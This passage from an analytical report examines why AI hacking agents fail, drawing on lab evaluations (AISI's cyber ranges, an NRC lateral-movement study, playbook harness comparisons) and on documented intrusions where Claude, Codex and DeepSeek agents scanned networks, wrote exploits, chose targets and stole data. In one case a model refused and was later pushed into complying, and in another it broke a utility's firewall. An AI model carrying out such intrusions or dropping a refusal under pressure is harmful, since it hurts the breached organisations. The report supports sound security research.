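Canada's National Research Council made the second attempt to sort failures, working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the plan they gave the models. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, in two scenarios that involved lateral movement through a simulated company network with no defenders.

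In scenario 1, the model started as an ordinary user on a workstation where an administrator was logged in. In scenario 2, it started with administrator rights on a server used to reach other machines and had to get from there to a restricted file. An expert in offensive security solved both scenarios by hand and divided the first into nine subtasks and the second into ten.

Each scenario had three levels of help. With an *expert plan*, the model received the ordered subtasks and a test for the success of each. With a *self-written plan*, it received the overall goal and wrote its own subtasks. Under *full autonomy*, it also had to explore the network and work out its objectives as it went along. Five other language models then read the record of each run and chose the main weakness. This table shows the most common choice for each of the four models with the fullest results:

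| Level of help | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert plan | Execution for three models, a tie between execution and planning for one | Planning for two, failure to adapt for one, a tie between these for one |
| Self-written plan | Planning for all four | Execution for three, a tie between execution and planning for one |
| Full autonomy | Planning for two, failure to adapt for one, a tie between planning and the harness for one | Planning for three, incomplete judging for one |

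The Scenario 1 results are what one might expect. The models mostly had trouble with commands when an expert supplied the plan, and they had trouble with planning when they had to write it themselves.

The pattern reversed in scenario 2. Even with the expert's subtasks, the models assumed without checking that passwords would work and that they had access to shared folders. No model reached the last three subtasks. All 20 judgments of these runs found no meaningful adaptation after a failure, meaning that the models reworded a command or switched tools but kept the same underlying assumption. A list of subtasks is evidently an incomplete plan, because the model still has to work out how to do each one and what must be true before it starts.

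#### Installing the remote-control program

When following their own plans in scenario 2, the models repeatedly failed at a basic use of the command-and-control framework Caldera, installing the small program through which it controls a machine. Some used the wrong program file, and others left placeholders or unfilled variables in the command. Some concluded that the program had connected back to the server just because a process had started.

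Here the obstacle was operating the framework. Caldera could have managed the machine once the program was running, but the models couldn't get it running. This is evidence against the argument's second premise, at least for models from late 2025 that had to do the installation themselves. Incalmo handled the same job with ordinary code, which may be one reason models got further with it.

It may also help explain the reversal. Lohrasbi and colleagues' judges looked for the point where useful progress stopped. A run that gets stuck on the installation may never reach the password problems that would have exposed a bad plan. The label "execution" would then be correct for that run but would be little evidence of how well the model could have planned the rest.

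#### How much weight the labels can bear

Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the best run for each combination of model, scenario and level of help. This shows what limits a model in its best runs, but not how often each problem occurs. They also left GPT-4o-mini out of some settings because it couldn't produce output in the format the harness needed. That is a basic execution failure, so leaving it out understates the weakest model's problems with execution.

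The runs also include successes. In scenario 1, Opus 4.5 wrote its own plan, switched from extracting passwords to guessing them, and reached the goal. The judges still chose planning as its main weakness.

At least four of the five judges agreed in only 12 of the 23 runs in the table. In some of the others, the most common label had just two votes. No human expert checked the labels, and language models could agree simply because they tend to judge in similar ways. The study covered two scenarios with one run per setting, which is too little to support percentages for AI agents in general. It is best read as showing that the bottleneck differs between scenarios.

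### Why one failure can have several causes

A wrong assumption can look like an execution error. In the Canadian study, some models treated a password for one account as valid for a different account in another domain. When the login failed, they switched to another tool and tried again. The log of such a run contains a series of failed commands, though each may be well written. Someone counting failed commands would therefore attribute the failure to execution, when the mistake was the assumption about the password.

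The judges' more detailed notes show that failures in choosing and executing often occur together. For self-written plans in scenario 2, where execution was the most common label, 13 of 20 judgments mentioned badly constructed commands and 12 mentioned unsupported assumptions.

An execution failure can also look like a planning failure. When a command fails because one setting is missing, a misleading error message, like those GPT-4o received in the earlier Active Directory trials, can make the model give up on the right server. A reviewer who reads the log sees the agent abandon the best target and may blame its planning, even though the plan might have worked with a clearer error message.

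Missing knowledge can also look like poor planning. Deng and colleagues describe a practice machine on which the original PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them. PentestGPT v2 gave up on cracking and found a way to log in without the password. Better planning may have helped, but v2 also had a document in its library describing the weakness that made this login possible. Without that document, an agent that gave up early might have had no other route to try.

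Some failures come from misunderstanding rather than from bad choices or bad execution. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that try to work out how compiled programs behave, identifies comprehension as the bottleneck in one of its sets of challenges. The failed agents recovered the general structure of a program but didn't understand the details they needed. The two studies of hacking agents classify such problems differently. Deng and colleagues count misread output as a capability gap, while Lohrasbi and colleagues have a separate category for wrong beliefs about the state of the attack.

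The harness can also be at fault. In the Canadian study, the model that planned the attack also checked whether each step had succeeded, and it sometimes accepted the creation of a file as proof that a command had worked. In 72–100% of the judgments, depending on the setting, this checking step or another part of the harness was found to have contributed to the failure. If the checker wrongly reports success, even a good planner will base the next step on something that didn't happen.

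Human experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 records of AI agents working together on general tasks. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, and often both answers were reasonable. For example, one expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code.

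*DeFA* (2026) proposes the stricter approach of looking for a step where a correct alternative was available and would have turned the failure into a success. A language model estimates what would have happened, so the result is still a judgement. Rerunning the attack from the corrected step would be better, although a run with both a bad plan and a bad command might still fail if only one were corrected.

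Researchers can also correct the whole plan and leave the execution to the model. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), an agent given human-written plans for ordinary web tasks still succeeded only 36.4% of the time. The plans were sound, so execution was clearly a major problem. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) also separates planning from execution, by checking whether agents follow the plans they announce. Hacking agents need this kind of test too, because researchers can't tell from an attack's final result whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

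### Where newer agents fail

Older agents often failed in simple ways. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, found that agents from the GPT-4 period kept issuing malformed commands even after being corrected, and repeated finished tasks because they had lost track of the results. Newer models do this less, so percentages based on older runs soon go out of date. The 200 failures that Deng and colleagues studied came from models no newer than Gemini 3 Flash, and the Canadian study's models date from 2025 or earlier.

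More recent work suggests that fixing one kind of failure exposes the other. Li and colleagues read the records of 56 runs on their ten new machines that had failed to gain full control. Their own agent, MazeRunner, uses a separate reviewer to diagnose failed actions, and keeps a lasting record of its tasks and clues. A run could have more than one cause of failure:

| Agent | Failed runs | With a planning error | With faulty code or a faulty attack |
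|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 55% | 25% |
| PentestGPT v2 | 19 | 68% | 37% |
| MazeRunner | 17 | 29% | 53% |

MazeRunner made fewer planning errors, but execution failures were more common in its failed runs. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the agent got past the early stages more often and so reached the steps where an exploit has to fit its target. They judged their own agent and had few runs, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the difference.

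The choice of model affected execution failures more than planning failures. Across all three agents, about half of the failed runs involved planning errors, whether the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Execution failures occurred in 25% of the failed runs with Sonnet and 50% with DeepSeek. A model's skill with code and commands therefore still made a visible difference, even though all the agents had the usual free tools.

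*Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes a similar change. VulnBot, an older agent, declared success too early, confused its own records and missed important signals in long outputs. A new agent that tracked its progress in a more structured way failed mostly on expert-level tasks, which required combining several vulnerabilities and detailed knowledge of how particular software works internally.

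But recent models still have planning problems. In *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), an older harness with the open model Kimi K2.5 failed on two of three practice machines. In the failed runs it kept varying the same unsuccessful approach, although it had already found information that pointed to a better one. Claude Opus 4.8 took over each of the three machines in all three of its runs. All three machines have public solutions that may have been in the models' training data.

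Lovelace and colleagues then tried a longer target with Claude Opus 5. All three runs reached the limit of 60 decisions without gaining access. In each run, the model ordered about 25 tasks to gather details and about 30 to test ideas. Two of the final records contain no exploitation attempts, and the third contains four failed ones. The model never ordered two tasks with the same objective, so forgetting doesn't seem to have been the problem. Lovelace and colleagues blame planning, because the model kept dividing the same two exposed services into smaller and smaller questions.

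The logs fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that keeps testing because it doesn't recognise the flaw, or doesn't know how to exploit it, and has nothing better to try. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to tell Opus 5 which weakness to target and see whether it could exploit it.

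## What changed once models could write working commands themselves?

Another way to find out what a model lacks is to compare it with a newer model that may have the missing skill. Anthropic did this in January 2026 on a simulated copy of Equifax's network. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a plain shell and Kali's tools, the same model with Incalmo's task layer, and Sonnet 4.5 with only the shell and Kali's tools.

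With only the shell, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for passwords, treated the environment as too restricted, and stopped without scanning the network it was supposed to attack. With Incalmo, it found the web servers in seconds, took control of them, found the credentials for 48 databases, and copied the data from all of them.

Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in 2 of 5 trials. It scanned the web server in about two minutes, identified the application as using Apache Struts, and recalled the flaw behind the real Equifax breach. It then wrote a working exploit instead of using a packaged one. Through the compromised server, it found keys to the databases and used them to copy data. But on 5 of the 9 simulated networks in Anthropic's tests, it made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

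### What the newer model had gained

Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 could already reason strategically when software handled the details, but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. If that is right, the gain came partly from command-level knowledge, which counts against the argument that existing frameworks can substitute for it. Sonnet 3.5 planned well enough to empty every database once Incalmo took over execution, and the newer model could do without Incalmo because it knew the flaw and could write the code.

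But planning probably improved too. Sonnet 3.5 failed to scan the target, a planning mistake it made before it could get any exploit wrong. Scanning is one of only five kinds of task in Incalmo, so the task layer gave the model a strong hint about where to begin, as well as carrying out the scan.

The new skill also gave attackers little extra help on this network, since exploits for the Struts flaw are free to download. Testing Sonnet 4.5 on a famous flaw from 2017 doesn't show whether it could write an exploit for a flaw that has no published exploit.

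The change was also more gradual than the contrast between Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 suggests. Sonnet 4, which came between them, had already stolen data from one database server in Singer and colleagues' Equifax copy by writing shell commands. Anthropic lists Sonnet 4.5 as stealing two or more database files, compared with 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo. Because Sonnet 4.5 had only five trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

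Like Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 tended to send each new command through the original exploit, which was unreliable. This mattered little on the Equifax network, where the databases sit directly behind the web servers, but it may help explain why the model made no progress on some of the other networks.

### "The Last Ones"

The UK's AISI has tested newer models on a longer attack in a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts inside the network with no credentials and has to reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing credentials, lateral movement and working out how a compiled program behaves. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI thanked SpecterOps, which maintains BloodHound,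 for its expertise in designing and building the ranges, according to the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the early results. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack twice as often as the first version.

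The most recent figures, from July 2026, are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release for anyone to download.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
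| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the attack at least once. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best in AISI's chart, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both got close to the end of the attack on average. These tests had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the range was deliberately built with a route to the database.

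*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up as a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with Kali's tools and some additional hacking tools. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the software condensed the record of the attack when it grew too long. AISI compared different models with the same tools, but did not compare the same model with and without frameworks. The rise from 16 steps to 28.5 could therefore come from better use of the packaged tools, better code written in their place, or better planning.

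AISI describes its ranges as tests of both planning and execution, and it doesn't try to separate them. AISI warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the record of completed steps can't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for one step, or it may be unable to sustain planning and execution over a long attack. Even the second explanation combines the two abilities, and the argument about frameworks depends on distinguishing them.

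If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the run, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 21% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of ten, which would happen by chance only about 9% of the time, so a few steps are probably much harder than the rest. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which is consistent with this explanation. Stopping at one difficult step weakly suggests that a model lacks a particular skill rather than that it has lost track of its plan. But a step can also be difficult because it depends on something the model found hours earlier.

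### Single skills and whole operations

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a still newer model, compares single skills with whole operations more directly. The company tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both separate tasks and the multi-stage scenarios of CyScenarioBench.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
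| Separate tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at nearly all the separate network attacks but only about a quarter of the scenarios. Its score on single skills would have been a poor guide to what it could do in a long operation, which fits the weak version of the claim.

However, the gap doesn't have to come from planning. An attack with eight steps that each work 85% of the time succeeds in about 27% of attempts (0.85⁸), even if the attacker chooses every step perfectly. This doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's failures as easily, because it never failed a separate network attack or exploit but still failed 41% of the time in the scenarios. Either it makes mistakes connecting the steps, or the steps in the scenarios are harder than the separate tasks.

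### Making an attack possible, or only cheaper

An attack framework can still be useful to a model that doesn't strictly need it. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying pays on average

c / p

for one success. When *p* is zero, no budget is large enough, and a tool that raises it above zero makes the attack possible. When *p* is already above zero, a tool can make the attack more reliable by raising *p*, or cheaper by lowering *c*.

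AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. If such a run had a 10% chance of success, one success would cost $850 on average. A tool that tripled the chance of success would cut this to about $283, and one that halved the cost of a run would cut it to $425.

The same run costs about $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts help only if DeepSeek fails by chance, and not if it always stops at a step it can't perform.

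A handful of trials often can't show whether *p* is zero or just low. A model with a 26% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Anthropic's finding about the five networks is stronger evidence than repeated failures alone, because Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on them. For that model, Incalmo probably made some attacks possible. No comparable test shows this for the newest models, several of which have completed "The Last Ones" without a task layer like Incalmo's.

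#### Taking tools away

Researchers can measure what a tool adds by removing it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes such a test on two collections of hacking challenges, in which the agents lost basic tools such as Python, the shell or a text editor. The tools mostly made the agents more efficient. Performance fell slightly without them, and the agents generally found simple workarounds, although one model struggled without the shell. The agents also used more tokens when Python or the shell was missing. Because the agents replaced the missing tools too easily, the researchers want harsher tests, such as preventing agents from running shell commands through Python.

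*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had AI agents reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents often used ready-made programs for configuring parts of the kernel. When the researchers removed these programs, some success rates rose and others fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The agents instead read more of the kernel's source code and wrote their own programs to interact with it. The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but the agents clearly didn't depend on the ready-made programs.

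Neither study took an attack framework away from an agent working inside a company network. Operating-system utilities are also easier to replace than Impacket, which contains years of work on Windows protocols.

#### Tools or instructions for using them

A model with access to every tool can still use them badly. *KaliBench* (2026) tests whether models can write exact commands for the tools in Kali. When the researchers shortened the list of tools, the models mostly chose the right one but still got optional settings and their values wrong. Giving the models documentation improved the results more than anything else the researchers tried, which suggests that the models often understood the request but didn't know the details of the tool.

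KaliBench allows only one reply, so it measures a model's first attempt. An agent with a shell can read the error message, open the manual and try again. A model with a low score is therefore more likely to be slow at attacks than incapable of them.

The largest recent comparison of agents with and without such instructions is *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026). It used the five-server Active Directory network that Happe and Cito had attacked. In both set-ups, the models had the same Kali tools, including Impacket and BloodHound, and started with an ordinary user's password. Beyond that, one set-up gave them only a shell and a general instruction to test the whole network.

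In the other, they worked inside NeuroSploit, a harness that dos Santos built. It contains 22 playbooks for individual Active Directory techniques and 7 for longer attack chains. Each playbook lists the tool commands, the decision points, and the evidence that counts as success. The harness also chooses which playbooks to use, records what the models find, and has a second model check each claim.

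Dos Santos ran each set-up three times with a limit of eight hours and reports the median. Only three models, all versions of Claude Opus, took part in both set-ups:

| Model and set-up | Planted types of weakness confirmed | Stages of attack chains completed | Time to take over all three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, playbooks | 100% | 100% | 134 minutes |
| Opus 4.7, playbooks | 100% | 97% | 152 minutes |
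| Opus 4.6, playbooks | 96% | 92% | 182 minutes |
| Opus 4.8, shell only | 54% | 25% | Over 400 minutes |
| Opus 4.7, shell only | 39% | 14% | Not within 8 hours |
| Opus 4.6, shell only | 21% | 9% | Not within 8 hours |

With Opus 4.8, the playbooks also cut the cost of the whole test from $148.60 to $112.40 and the cost per confirmed finding from $8.26 to $3.63.

Both set-ups included the usual attack tools, such as Impacket and BloodHound, so this difference measures how much expert instructions and careful record-keeping help a model that already has those tools, not how much the tools themselves add. Conti's manual similarly helped recruits who already had Cobalt Strike. The playbooks contain both plans and commands, so the comparison also doesn't separate planning from execution.

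In dos Santos's tests, GPT-6 Astra, which took part only with the playbooks, wrote a valid command at the first attempt 97% of the time, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 confirmed 96% of the planted types of weakness in 182 minutes, while Astra confirmed 100% in 118 minutes. When somebody else had written good instructions and the model could retry, its accuracy with commands affected the attack's speed far more than how far the attack got. Without the playbooks, the gap between the oldest and newest Opus models was much wider, but differences in planning and knowledge of attacks may explain that as much as skill with commands does.

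The study may well overstate the gain from playbooks. Its only author, Dos Santos, also built the harness, and the playbooks closely match the weaknesses planted in the network. The paper's counts also conflict. Three runs with each of three models make nine shell-only runs, but the failure analysis refers to 27. That analysis counts 104 false findings in total, while another passage gives seven to nine per run, which fits neither number of runs.

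The shell-only models may also have had an unusually poor set-up. Happe and Cito's much smaller harness, Cochise, has no library of playbooks like NeuroSploit's, but it took over all three domains in most of its runs with Opus 4.7. In dos Santos's test, the same model with only a shell failed to take over all three in eight hours. A small harness with a separate planner may therefore provide much of what an intruder needs.

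The share of weaknesses confirmed is also a better measure for a security tester, who wants to find every weakness, than for an intruder, who needs only one route that works. With only a shell, Opus 4.8 never completed the attacks on certificates or on the trust between separate parts of the network, but it confirmed that it could copy a domain's password data, which requires very high privileges. For that model, the playbooks seem to have made domain compromise faster and more thorough without being necessary for it.

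*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) argues that it is fairer to compare a specialised agent with an ordinary coding agent running on the same model. Coding agents already inspect files, write code, run commands and revise their work, and web attacks involve much the same activities. If the ordinary agent does equally well, the specialised design contributes less than its score suggests. For example, Li and colleagues found that PentestGPT v2 barely beat plain Claude Code.

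Deng and colleagues' tool layer also supplied documentation, but on the same Active Directory network it had not improved results by itself. Dos Santos's results may differ because a playbook describes a whole attack, while the tool layer mostly helps with one tool at a time.

#### Attack graphs as memory

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI agents for penetration testing, describes security tools as packaged expert experience that lets an agent cover common weaknesses quickly, but notes that most standard tools handle each request separately and keep no memory between requests. The agent therefore has to remember which password came from which machine and what it might open.

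In *Thinking in Graphs*, dos Santos (2026) claims that models have seemed unable to chain attacks together mainly because a context window is a bad place to store the chain. The paper's remedy is to give an ordinary coding agent an attack graph as external memory. The agent stores machines, credentials, weaknesses and attack steps in a database, with links that show what each step requires and provides. It can then query the database for the shortest path to a goal, as BloodHound's users do, instead of rereading its notes.

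The demonstration used invented data based on the same Active Directory network. The database returned an eight-link path, and the agent read about 98% less text than if it had reread the full record. This was a single run with no control group, and it didn't test whether the agent broke into more machines. It also didn't show whether a model can fill in the graph correctly from messy tool output, which is where a real attack could go wrong.

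The results on "The Last Ones" suggest that such a graph isn't necessary, at least on a network of about 20 machines. Its more likely benefit is to reduce costs, though by much less than 98%. In dos Santos's Active Directory tests, the Opus models used about a quarter of their tokens to keep track of the attack from one stage to the next. Even if a graph removed nearly all of that work, the models would still need the other three-quarters, mostly to carry out attacks, explore the network and check results.

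## What did AI supply in documented intrusions?

In most laboratory tests, researchers choose the target and supply the tools. Real intruders have to find both, so reports of actual intrusions can show how many of these choices the intruders left to AI. The reports also describe which existing tools the intruders used, what code the model wrote, and what failed.

The AI and the people behind it both did a lot of the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

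### What Claude and its operators each did

The operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was therefore between 1% and 14%. But time is a poor measure of who did the planning, because choosing a victim takes only seconds and the rest of the attack depends on that choice.

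The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. The code it wrote itself mostly connected these tools to Claude. A well-resourced state group evidently saw little need to build new tools, which supports the first premise of the argument about frameworks.

The campaign is weaker evidence that AI mainly adds planning. In the example above, Claude also wrote a custom payload for the flaw it had found and confirmed that the attack worked, which is command-level skill. The operators made the biggest planning decisions themselves. They left Claude most of the execution and the planning between approvals, such as working out which stolen password opened which service.

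It is unclear how much of that planning Claude did. Anthropic's report first describes Claude as the orchestrator, which split each attack into small tasks for other copies of itself. It later calls Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose logic tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. If the second description is right, ordinary software did some of the planning, as it did in Incalmo.

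Claude also made mistakes that its operators had to catch. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can't check much of this account. The report names no victims and lists no technical traces that other investigators could look for. It bases the 80–90% figure on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't show the calculation. No person could type several requests per second, but a simple script could send them that fast, so the speed doesn't prove that a model chose them.

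Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Ten months later, Google said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Both statements can be true because the campaign involved human approvals, so it wasn't fully autonomous.

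### When the plan stopped working

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a less skilled attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. Companies use these devices as firewalls and for remote access. AWS's report on its investigation, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low-to-medium technical ability and a probable financial motive.

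The attacker got into the devices by using weak or reused passwords on management pages that were open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. Their settings gave the attacker more passwords and a map of the network behind them. The attacker then used well-known tools, including Impacket, the password-stealing tool Mimikatz and Meterpreter, a remote-control program that comes with Metasploit. With these tools, the attacker compromised Active Directory in several organisations and copied its complete store of credentials.

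AI supplied plans and code. The plans listed tasks in order of priority, with instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. Some cited academic research on AI hacking agents. The models also wrote a reconnaissance program and many scripts. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working credentials, and asked how to reach systems that the existing tools couldn't reach.

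But the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. AWS found notes recording that services were already patched, that the necessary ports were closed, or that a flaw didn't affect the victim's operating system version. The commands in the AI's plans were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when conditions differed, compile custom exploits, or work out why an attack had failed. When defences were strong, the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

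This case is close to a real-world test of the strong version of the claim, because the attacker had free frameworks and AI-written plans but little command-level skill. That combination worked on badly protected networks and rarely on others. But some of the targets may have had no exploitable flaw, in which case an expert might have failed too.

The attacker also seems to have carried out much of the AI's advice by hand. An agent that runs its own commands can read an error message and try again, as Claude Code did in RAND's retest. Mandiant investigated an intruder who used AI this way in the second quarter of 2026. According to Help Net Security, the intruder broke into an organisation's cloud systems and stole thousands of other organisations' credentials. The intruder used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run the campaign. It took less than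 six hours, and the agents fixed technical problems along the way.

#### An agent that chose its own targets

Even an agent that can adapt may fail. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the records of a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave the DeepSeek model control of an open-source agent called Hermes. In a session in May 2026, the agent chose which software to attack and which servers to try.

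The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 Langflow servers online, and identified one running a vulnerable version. The exploit needed a particular setting or a piece of information that the server didn't expose, so the agent gave up on Langflow. It then compared ten families of products by how widely organisations used them, and searched for popular new exploits.

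The agent chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because many people had bookmarked the exploit. A search showed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the versions of roughly 40, and found three that were vulnerable. It noticed only afterward that the exploit required a file-upload form open to anyone, while the forms it had found required a login. It scanned more than 50 other servers without finding a suitable form, and the recovered record ends there.

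Most of this is planning, and some of it is quite good. The agent quickly gave up on a product it had little hope of exploiting, which many agents in laboratory tests failed to do. But it chose n8n before checking what the exploit needed, as a novice might pick the right Metasploit module for a server that doesn't meet its preconditions.

The same hacker had more success working by hand. They stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use to manage network traffic, and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a programming tool. The hacker returned to a Malaysian government body over several days and refined the attack's settings. Unit 42 confirmed no break-in by the autonomous agent across more than 460 attempted targets.

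The manual attacks used different flaws and the hacker was a self-described security researcher, so this wasn't a fair comparison between human and AI. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin and would have succeeded against servers with weaker settings. That may be true, but the agent was responsible for finding such servers. Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, which seems generous for a search that checked about 40 servers closely.

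Retellings have made the agent sound more independent than the evidence supports. Unit 42 wrote only that it couldn't recover any instructions after the first, but *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from the security centre UT Austin RSOC, describes the operator sending one instruction and walking away.

### Attackers who gave goals instead of commands

Other attackers got further by handing whole tasks to commercial coding agents. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 sessions that one attacker left on a compromised server in 2026. The files document breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker mostly used a copy of Claude Code taken from a software developer's server, with the Opus 4.5 model, and occasionally used OpenAI's Codex.

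The attacker's instructions were often as vague as "recon this". According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude researched the exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that it had access and collected data. The OALABS researchers concluded that the attacker seemed short of both "structure and technical execution", and that Claude made up for much of this. Their "structure" is roughly what this report calls planning, so in their view Claude's help went well beyond planning.

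Claude also wrote reports that estimated how much money the stolen data might bring in. The models refused more often at this stage than during the break-ins, but the attacker eventually got a list of ways to profit. The logs contain no confirmation that any of them worked. For this attacker, AI seems to have removed the technical obstacles but not the business ones, which fits Saxe's view that technical ability isn't what holds most attackers back.

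#### Choosing what to steal

Ransomware groups already know how to make money from a breach, and an attacker linked to one of them has used AI to find the most valuable data. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that the attacker used Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, in six organisations in late June 2026. Gambit Security, which studied the case, linked the attacker with medium confidence to a ransomware group called The Gentlemen.

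Claude ran reconnaissance and attack commands, wrote scripts, and identified important servers, such as those holding backups. At one victim, the operator asked which databases were most important, and Claude named the live production database and the store of client documents. Claude then used the victim's own database software to make copies, and the operator took one of them.

BloodHound can't do that kind of planning, because its map of permissions doesn't show which database a business depends on. Conti had tried to teach the same judgement with a manual that described where companies usually keep valuable data, whereas Claude could look at what a particular company had.

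Claude did less well when operating equipment at an Australian energy utility. It tried to change a firewall's settings, and when its first method failed, it edited a copy of the whole configuration and uploaded it. The firewall became unreachable. An outage at a power company is likely to bring a quick response from technical staff. Claude also left descriptions and labels on victims' systems that could have revealed the attack. In another intrusion, it recognised a live system and refused to continue, although the operator later got it to comply.

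Gambit found that AI also had mixed results in a second ransomware case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the Aurora group ran Claude Sonnet through Cursor, a coding tool, against ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026. The agent scanned networks, installed remote-access software and attempted attacks on certificates, but it didn't always succeed.

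#### Making sense of unfamiliar systems

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several attackers who relied on Claude to understand their victims' systems. Some were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. They often didn't understand a victim's network, so they gave Claude a goal, such as finding a use for a stolen credential, and let it examine the system, write scripts and keep going until it was done.

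Most of these intrusions started with stolen credentials. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

Making sense of an unfamiliar system helps with both planning and execution, so it is hard to classify as either. Attack frameworks also do it poorly. A packaged exploit works the same way everywhere, but an attacker with a developer's token has to work out what to do with it from how that company has set up its cloud accounts.

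In all its cases, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. The company reports that no operation depended on an entirely new technique, although some attackers used Claude to write custom malware or find previously unknown flaws.

### Agent frameworks that anyone can download

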